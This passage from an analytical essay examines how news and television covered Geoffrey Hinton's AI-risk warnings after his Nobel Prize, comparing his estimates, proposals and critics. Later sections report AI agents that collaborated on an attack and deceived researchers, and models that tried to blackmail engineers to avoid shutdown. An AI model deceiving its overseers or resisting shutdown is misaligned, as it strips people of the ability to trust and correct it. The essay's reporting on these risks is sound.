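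AP, by contrast, put the remark well down in a story about whether scientists now depend on the technology industry, and followed it with Hinton's explanation and OpenAI's statement. Readers of the story on ABC News's website therefore got a fuller account than *Fortune*'s viewers did. The Canadian technology site BetaKit used the remark as a pull quote in its prize report and then titled a newsletter *Canada's AI godfather takes a shot at Sam Altman*.

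The University of Toronto, which hosted the event, left the remark out of its article *In his words*. The article quotes Hinton on his clever students up to "They've gone on to do great things", the sentence just before the remark, then moves on to his thanks to two colleagues, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. It is a selection of themes and did not have to include everything, but stopping exactly there looks like a choice, and an understandable one for a university celebrating a prize.

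Other stories probably omitted the remark for more ordinary reasons. The BBC and PBS web stories drew on the Stockholm call and may have been finished before the Toronto event. The same goes for *Canadian AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton ‘flabbergasted’ after winning Nobel Prize* (Deschamps, 2024), a long story for The Canadian Press. It names Sutskever as one of Hinton's students and does not mention the firing, but it also quotes nothing else that Hinton said at the press conference.

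There is no confirmed television broadcast of the remark. The most likely place for it was CBC's report on *The National*, which covered Hinton's part in training today's AI leaders, but the University of Toronto's summary of that report doesn't mention Altman. Another programme may well have used the clip without leaving a transcript, since the press conference was on YouTube and newsrooms had already covered Altman's dismissal at length. ABC News, for example, published a minute-long video about his reinstatement with its article *Sam Altman to remain as CEO of OpenAI, rejoin board* (Deliso, 2024). From the surviving evidence, though, it appears that websites and the technology press covered the remark and television did not.

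### Young researchers, computing power and the committee

Hinton spent much of the press conference on other things. He praised Canada for funding "basic curiosity-driven research", which he said had produced all the advances in neural networks. He recalled that most people in AI had been very confident that these networks would never work. He advised researchers to hold on to a belief until they understood why it was wrong.

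He also repeated the morning's warning, again after describing the benefits, and said that "quite a few good researchers" believed AI would become more intelligent than people within 20 years. Hetzner quoted him as saying of possible catastrophes, "We don't know how to avoid them all at present." The university's version lacks the word "all", which changes the meaning from not knowing how to avoid some of them to not knowing how to avoid any.

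That morning, Hinton had told Adam Smith that governments should make companies spend more on safety. At the press conference he was more specific, saying that many of the best young researchers should work on AI safety and that governments should force large companies to provide the computing facilities they need. Academics can't easily study the most powerful systems on their own equipment. Michael Kearns, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told AP that even a relatively modest AI system takes resources "well beyond those of your typical research university". Hinton did not say which governments should go first or how much computing power they should demand.

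BetaKit asked Hinton how he reconciled the award with his warnings. *‘AI godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton co-wins 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* reports him as saying that the Nobel committee had also recognised his advocacy for AI safety, but the prize citation names only discoveries and inventions in machine learning. The article paraphrases this part of his answer and quotes only what followed, that AI "will be wonderful" if people can keep it safe. Hinton may have meant something looser, perhaps that Ellen Moons had spoken about safe and ethical use when she announced the prize. BetaKit repeated the paraphrase in December in *Geoffrey Hinton decries tech companies chasing “short-term profits”*, again without comparing it with the citation.

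## From Nobel Week to November 2026: the laureate as a television voice on AI risk

By December 2024, strangers were asking Hinton for selfies, and a flight attendant had announced over the intercom that he was on board. He hoped this fame would help his warnings about AI risk, saying the prize would "make people take me more seriously", in the University of Toronto's *As his public stature grows, ‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton heads to* (2024). In October he had hoped the prize would also make him more credible about what language models understand.

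### Nobel Week

The Nobel website filmed an interview with Hinton in Stockholm on 6 December. He spent nearly six minutes answering a question about the greatest risks of AI, beginning with people misusing it, for instance to design viruses or make fake election videos. Bias worried him less than it worried others, because researchers can freeze a model and measure how it discriminates, while people behave differently once they know someone is measuring them. He then turned to loss of control. In Nobel Prize Outreach's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), he calls it crazy to say that everything will be fine and equally crazy to say that AI will inevitably take over. He gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would become smarter than people in five to 20 years, then changed the range to four to 19 when he remembered that his guess was a year old.

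At a press conference the next day, he repeated that he felt no guilty regret and would do the same research again. He said superintelligence was coming faster than he had expected, perhaps in five to 20 years, and he wished he had thought about safety earlier. He expected no regulation of autonomous weapons, since European rules exempt military uses of AI and the big arms suppliers were in a race. He named those suppliers as the United States, China, Russia, Britain, Israel and "possibly even Sweden, though I don't know", according to a Canadian Press story that ran as CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024).

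Hinton's Nobel lecture on 8 December was about the science. He promised to do "something very foolish", which was to explain a complicated technical idea, the Boltzmann machine, to a general audience without equations. He said that by 2009 two of his students had used it to prepare a neural network that recognised fragments of speech slightly better than the best existing methods, and that Google later built on this for Android phones. Researchers no longer use Boltzmann machines in that way, but he credited them with persuading the field that networks with many layers could work.

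He discussed the dangers in a separate question-and-answer session, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T's Geoffrey Hinton delivers Nobel lecture alongside co-laureate*. He said scientists had to agree on how to fix the problem before politicians could do much about it, and "we haven't finished the first thing yet".

On 10 December, when Ellen Moons presented Hinton to the King of Sweden, she called neural networks "powerful tools" for research and daily life. At the banquet that evening, Hinton said that AI would be a wonderful advance for humanity if people shared the gains equally, as Matti (2024) reported. He then warned about new viruses, weapons that choose their own victims and, finally, "digital beings" more intelligent than people. He said there was now evidence, which he didn't describe, that companies driven by short-term profits would not put safety first. BetaKit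 quoted his conclusion that these beings "are no longer science fiction".

Canadian viewers and readers could easily have missed Hinton's banquet speech. CTV News' *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton receives Nobel Prize in physics* opens with about 100 proud students and colleagues watching the ceremony at the University of Toronto, some in tears. The accompanying video from *CTV National News* also includes reaction from the university. The article first mentions the dangers of AI three paragraphs from the end and doesn't mention the banquet. The text came from The Canadian Press, and the Saskatchewan station CJME ran another version that quotes the banquet warning. CTV probably took the story before Hinton spoke, since the banquet followed the ceremony.

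Swedish Television interviewed Hinton at the banquet. Victoria Dyring asked him about being the only person in the room who was right and about how he dealt with other people's opinions. They also talked about his hobby, carpentry. Nobel Prize Outreach's online description of the interview doesn't mention risk, though the conversation may have touched on it. The description shows that a broadcaster could still treat Hinton as an interesting scientist with a hobby on the same night that he warned the banquet about losing control of AI.

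### From CBS to Channel 4

Brook Silva-Braga, who had interviewed Hinton for CBS in March 2023, did so again for a broadcast in April 2025. CBS News' *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* says Hinton earned the Nobel for his work on neural networks, "proposing in 1986 a method to predict the next word in a sequence". The method isn't in the Nobel citation, and the Boltzmann machine doesn't predict words. CBS probably meant a small network that Hinton trained with backpropagation in 1986.

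The citation is broad, and CBS was not alone in reading it broadly. In the 1980s, Terrence Sejnowski and Hinton agreed to split any Nobel that only one of them won for the Boltzmann machine. When Hinton won, Sejnowski refused his half of the money because he thought the award also covered later work, and the two men used it to set up a prize for young researchers. Even so, CBS's description makes the prize sound like an award for inventing the chatbot, which ties Hinton more closely to current systems than the Academy's reasons do.

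In the interview, Hinton compared AI to a cute tiger cub, which people should worry about unless they can be very sure it won't want to kill them when it grows up. He estimated a 10 to 20 per cent risk that AI would eventually take control. He also said that companies were lobbying for less regulation and should use about a third of their computing power for safety research. CBS asked each of the companies what share it used for this, and none gave a number. The written story includes no expert who disagrees with Hinton about the risk, although CBS had included one in 2023.

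Ian Bremmer interviewed Hinton for *GZERO World* in December 2025. GZERO Media's *The human cost of AI, with Geoffrey Hinton* introduces the prize more accurately than CBS did, as recognition for helping to build the neural networks behind generative AI. It also describes Hinton as a whistleblower who warns that the technology will "eventually destroy humanity itself". That wording presents as certain a risk that he had put at 10 to 20 per cent, and a year earlier he had called people who talk that way crazy. Bremmer accepted that the danger was real and asked how fast is too fast and whether there was a way to avoid the worst case.

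Hinton's appearances on CNN focused more on politics. Sometime after he turned 78 in December 2025, he said on *State of the Union* that technology lobbyists had "got to" President Trump and that Trump's attempt to prevent regulation was "crazy", The Daily Beast reported. In September 2026 a Republican senator tried to rush through a bill that would let the government shut down dangerous AI systems, and another Republican blocked it. Hinton told CNN that week that a "kill switch" would not work in the long run, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). He had given CNN a reason in 2023, when he said that a system smarter than people would be good at manipulating them.

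Hinton returned to the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September 2026. An Anthropic safety researcher had just put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, asked Hinton about it. He thought 10 per cent was reasonable and 1 per cent would be silly, but said that nobody knew how to make a proper estimate. *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 based on a *Business Insider* report, describes Derbyshire as astonished that he broadly agreed. In its account, she exclaims at the number but does not ask where it came from.

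That account also attributes the researcher's estimate to Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic. The BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) names Evan Hubinger instead. The BBC is closer to the source, so the Chinese story probably merged two Anthropic researchers who were in the news that week.

Siobhan Kennedy of *Channel 4 News* asked Hinton whether the worst cases were "over the top". He answered that there was a "significant chance" of AI exterminating people, and that people could still do a lot to prevent it. In Kennedy (2026), *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, published on 20 November, Hinton is glad that Anthropic talks about the dangers but doubts its argument that it should press on in case China gets there first. Kennedy credits the Nobel to his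 "pioneering work on machine learning and neural networks", which is close to the Nobel citation. She asks her readers why they wouldn't listen to a man who has devoted his life to understanding how AI works.

### Mothers, aliens and a year for Congress

Hinton's percentages look like successive versions of one forecast, but they answer different questions.

| Date | Interview | What Hinton was estimating | Estimate |
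| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2024 | BBC *Newsnight* | People having to confront AI that is trying to take over, in 5 to 20 years | About half |
| December 2024 | Nobel Prize Outreach | AI becoming smarter than people, in 5 to 20 years | 50% |
| April 2025 | CBS News | AI eventually taking control | 10–20% |
| September 2026 | BBC *Newsnight*, as reported by 凤凰网 | AI killing all humans | About 10% |

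The first and third are compatible if most takeover attempts fail. The third and fourth are compatible if AI might take control without killing everyone, which Hinton accepts is possible. But news stories have used the 10 to 20 per cent range for both human extinction and loss of control, so a viewer who hears only the number can't tell which Hinton means.

His proposed response to the danger changed more. In the Nobel interview of December 2024, he said that the only good example he knew of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He used it to show how rare such cases are, since it had taken a lot of evolution to produce. By August 2025 he had turned this exception into a plan, arguing that developers should give AI something like maternal instincts so that it would want to protect people even when it could outwit them. Fortune (2025)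 quoted him as saying, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me." He expected most AI systems with this instinct to keep it even if they could remove it, because a mother doesn't want her child to die.

This at least answers his objection that people can't expect to control something cleverer than themselves by force, but it leaves open how to build the instinct and how to check that it is there. On *GZERO World* he said only that people "have to somehow figure out" how to make AI care more about them than about itself.

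Hinton also began comparing AI to alien beings. A July 2025 interview with Nicholas Thompson was titled *Are we creating alien beings?* (Digital Watch, 2025), and Hinton later gave a talk at MIT called *Living with Alien Beings*. In the abstract, he promised to speculate on why the public is not more scared. Part of his answer was that people wrongly believe language models merely repeat patterns and can't have real desires. By October 2026 he was telling the *Guardian* that people had "only a couple of years" to adapt to these beings.

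The word "alien" seems to conflict with some of his other remarks. In Stockholm he had said that AI systems would "be like us", because they learn as people do, and that training one is like bringing up a child. He complained that companies let chatbots learn from everything, including the diaries of serial killers. The two descriptions are compatible if "alien" refers to AI's unfamiliarity and superior intelligence, and "like us" to how it learns, but they still give television viewers quite different impressions of what AI is.

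On 16 September 2026 Hinton also spoke at a private briefing that Bernie Sanders had convened for senators of both parties. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the other speakers as Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated an attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Afterwards Hinton told reporters that Congress might have only one year left to impose safety measures.

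He explained his reasoning to *The Atlantic* the following week, as Ma (2026) reported in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. If people asked an AI to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, he said, a moderately intelligent system might decide to get rid of the people, while a really smart one would realise that they wanted the reduction for their own benefit. Greater intelligence could therefore make AI safer if it cared about human well-being, but Hinton said that at present it cares mainly about completing the task. In 2023 he had illustrated the same argument about subgoals with a traveller looking for a taxi. Now he had the Hugging Face attack as an example, in which hundreds of agents told to exploit a software flaw had worked together and deceived the researchers about what they were doing.

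In December 2024 he had said that scientists needed to agree on a solution before politicians could act, but he no longer wanted Congress to wait. This was only a partial reversal, because the measure he now proposed, independent testing of models, doesn't require anyone to have solved the problem. He told *The Atlantic* that senators had responded well to a comparison with the American drug regulator, which checks that medicines are safe. He thought regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes.

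### Does the Nobel make him right?

A week after the briefing, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, attacked Hinton on Ezra Klein's *New York Times* podcast. "All of his predictions have been wrong," Huang said, adding that the estimate of 10 to 20 per cent was "not grounded on science". *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reported that he also called predictions of AI doom "hurtful". The two men had shared a science prize in Vietnam in December 2024, four days before Hinton received his Nobel. Huang would lose money if governments slowed AI down, because Nvidia sells the hardware for it, but this doesn't show that he is wrong about Hinton's record.

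"All" is certainly wrong. Hinton was right about neural networks for decades while most of his field was wrong. His best-known failure is his 2016 prediction that AI would replace radiologists at reading scans within five years. He has since admitted the mistake, saying he hadn't fully understood what radiologists do and had overlooked how much more health care people will use when it becomes easier to provide.

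Hinton erred in the other direction on general-purpose AI, which he had long expected to arrive much later. In Stockholm, he said he regretted putting off thinking about safety for that reason. His record gives good reason to distrust his dates, including the single year he gave Congress, but it doesn't show a steady habit of exaggeration.

Huang's complaint about science is harder to answer. There is no set of past superintelligences from which to calculate a percentage, and Hinton had said much the same on *Newsnight* two weeks before. Hinton replied in the *Guardian* on 13 October, as Constantin (2026) describes in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. He said he wasn't predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk, and that nobody would board a bus after hearing it had a 10 per cent chance of crashing. He added that people had recently dismissed as science fiction the idea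 of rogue agents communicating with one another, "and it's all happened".

The bus comparison shows that even an unlikely danger can justify precautions. But it depends on the 10 per cent figure, which Huang disputes. It also suggests staying off the bus altogether, whereas Hinton wants the medical benefits of AI and says regulation shouldn't act as a brake. His point about rogue agents is better evidence because it shows that some of what he feared was realistic, though agents that break into a company's computers are still a long way from taking control of humanity. On the day of the interview, he and Yoshua Bengio joined about 400 scientists in calling for an international body to set containment standards for AI models that can hack.

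The Nobel itself adds little to either side, since the physics committee did not assess anyone's forecasts. Hinton himself found the award odd. He told the Nobel website that he was "really a psychologist" and that he had spent a couple of days wondering whether he was dreaming. He also thinks the media nearly always mislead when they credit a scientific advance to one person. He told Zhao (2025) that AI would have arrived only a week or two later without him, so presenters who introduce him by his nickname seem to give him more credit than he claims.

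A better reason to listen to him is that he has worked on these systems for most of his life and gives arguments that other people can check. He also says how unsure he is, which headlines about his warnings often leave out. But his own account implies a limit to this expertise. He says that nobody programs what a neural network learns, and that people don't know exactly how the result will behave. That is a good reason for concern about control, and also a reason to doubt that anyone, including an inventor of the method, can forecast the goals of much more capable networks.

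The experts also disagree. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, so Kennedy's question about why people wouldn't listen to someone who has devoted his life to the subject applies equally to him. LeCun has long argued that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers can design AI to stay within limits that people set. Hinton responds with his argument about subgoals, which doesn't assume that AI starts with such a desire. According to Digital Watch, he rejected LeCun's optimism in the July 2025 interview and cited models that had tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down. Awards for past work can't settle their disagreement about whether developers can reliably choose an AI's goals.

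Hinton's Nobel may lead viewers to take his warnings more seriously than his arguments warrant. The host of *Big Technology Podcast* saw a possible example when he posted a clip of Hinton describing AI systems as beings like us. Most people who replied disagreed, but far more took the idea seriously than when he had interviewed Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who said in 2022 that a chatbot was sentient. Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI* quotes one reply, which said that Hinton was very likely wrong but that "he's Hinton because he's willing to make this bet". These were self-selected replies to a single clip, and chatbots had improved enormously since 2022, so the difference can't be attributed to the Nobel. To measure the prize's effect, researchers would have to show viewers the same warning, mention the Nobel to a randomly chosen group of them, and compare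 how worried the two groups were afterwards.
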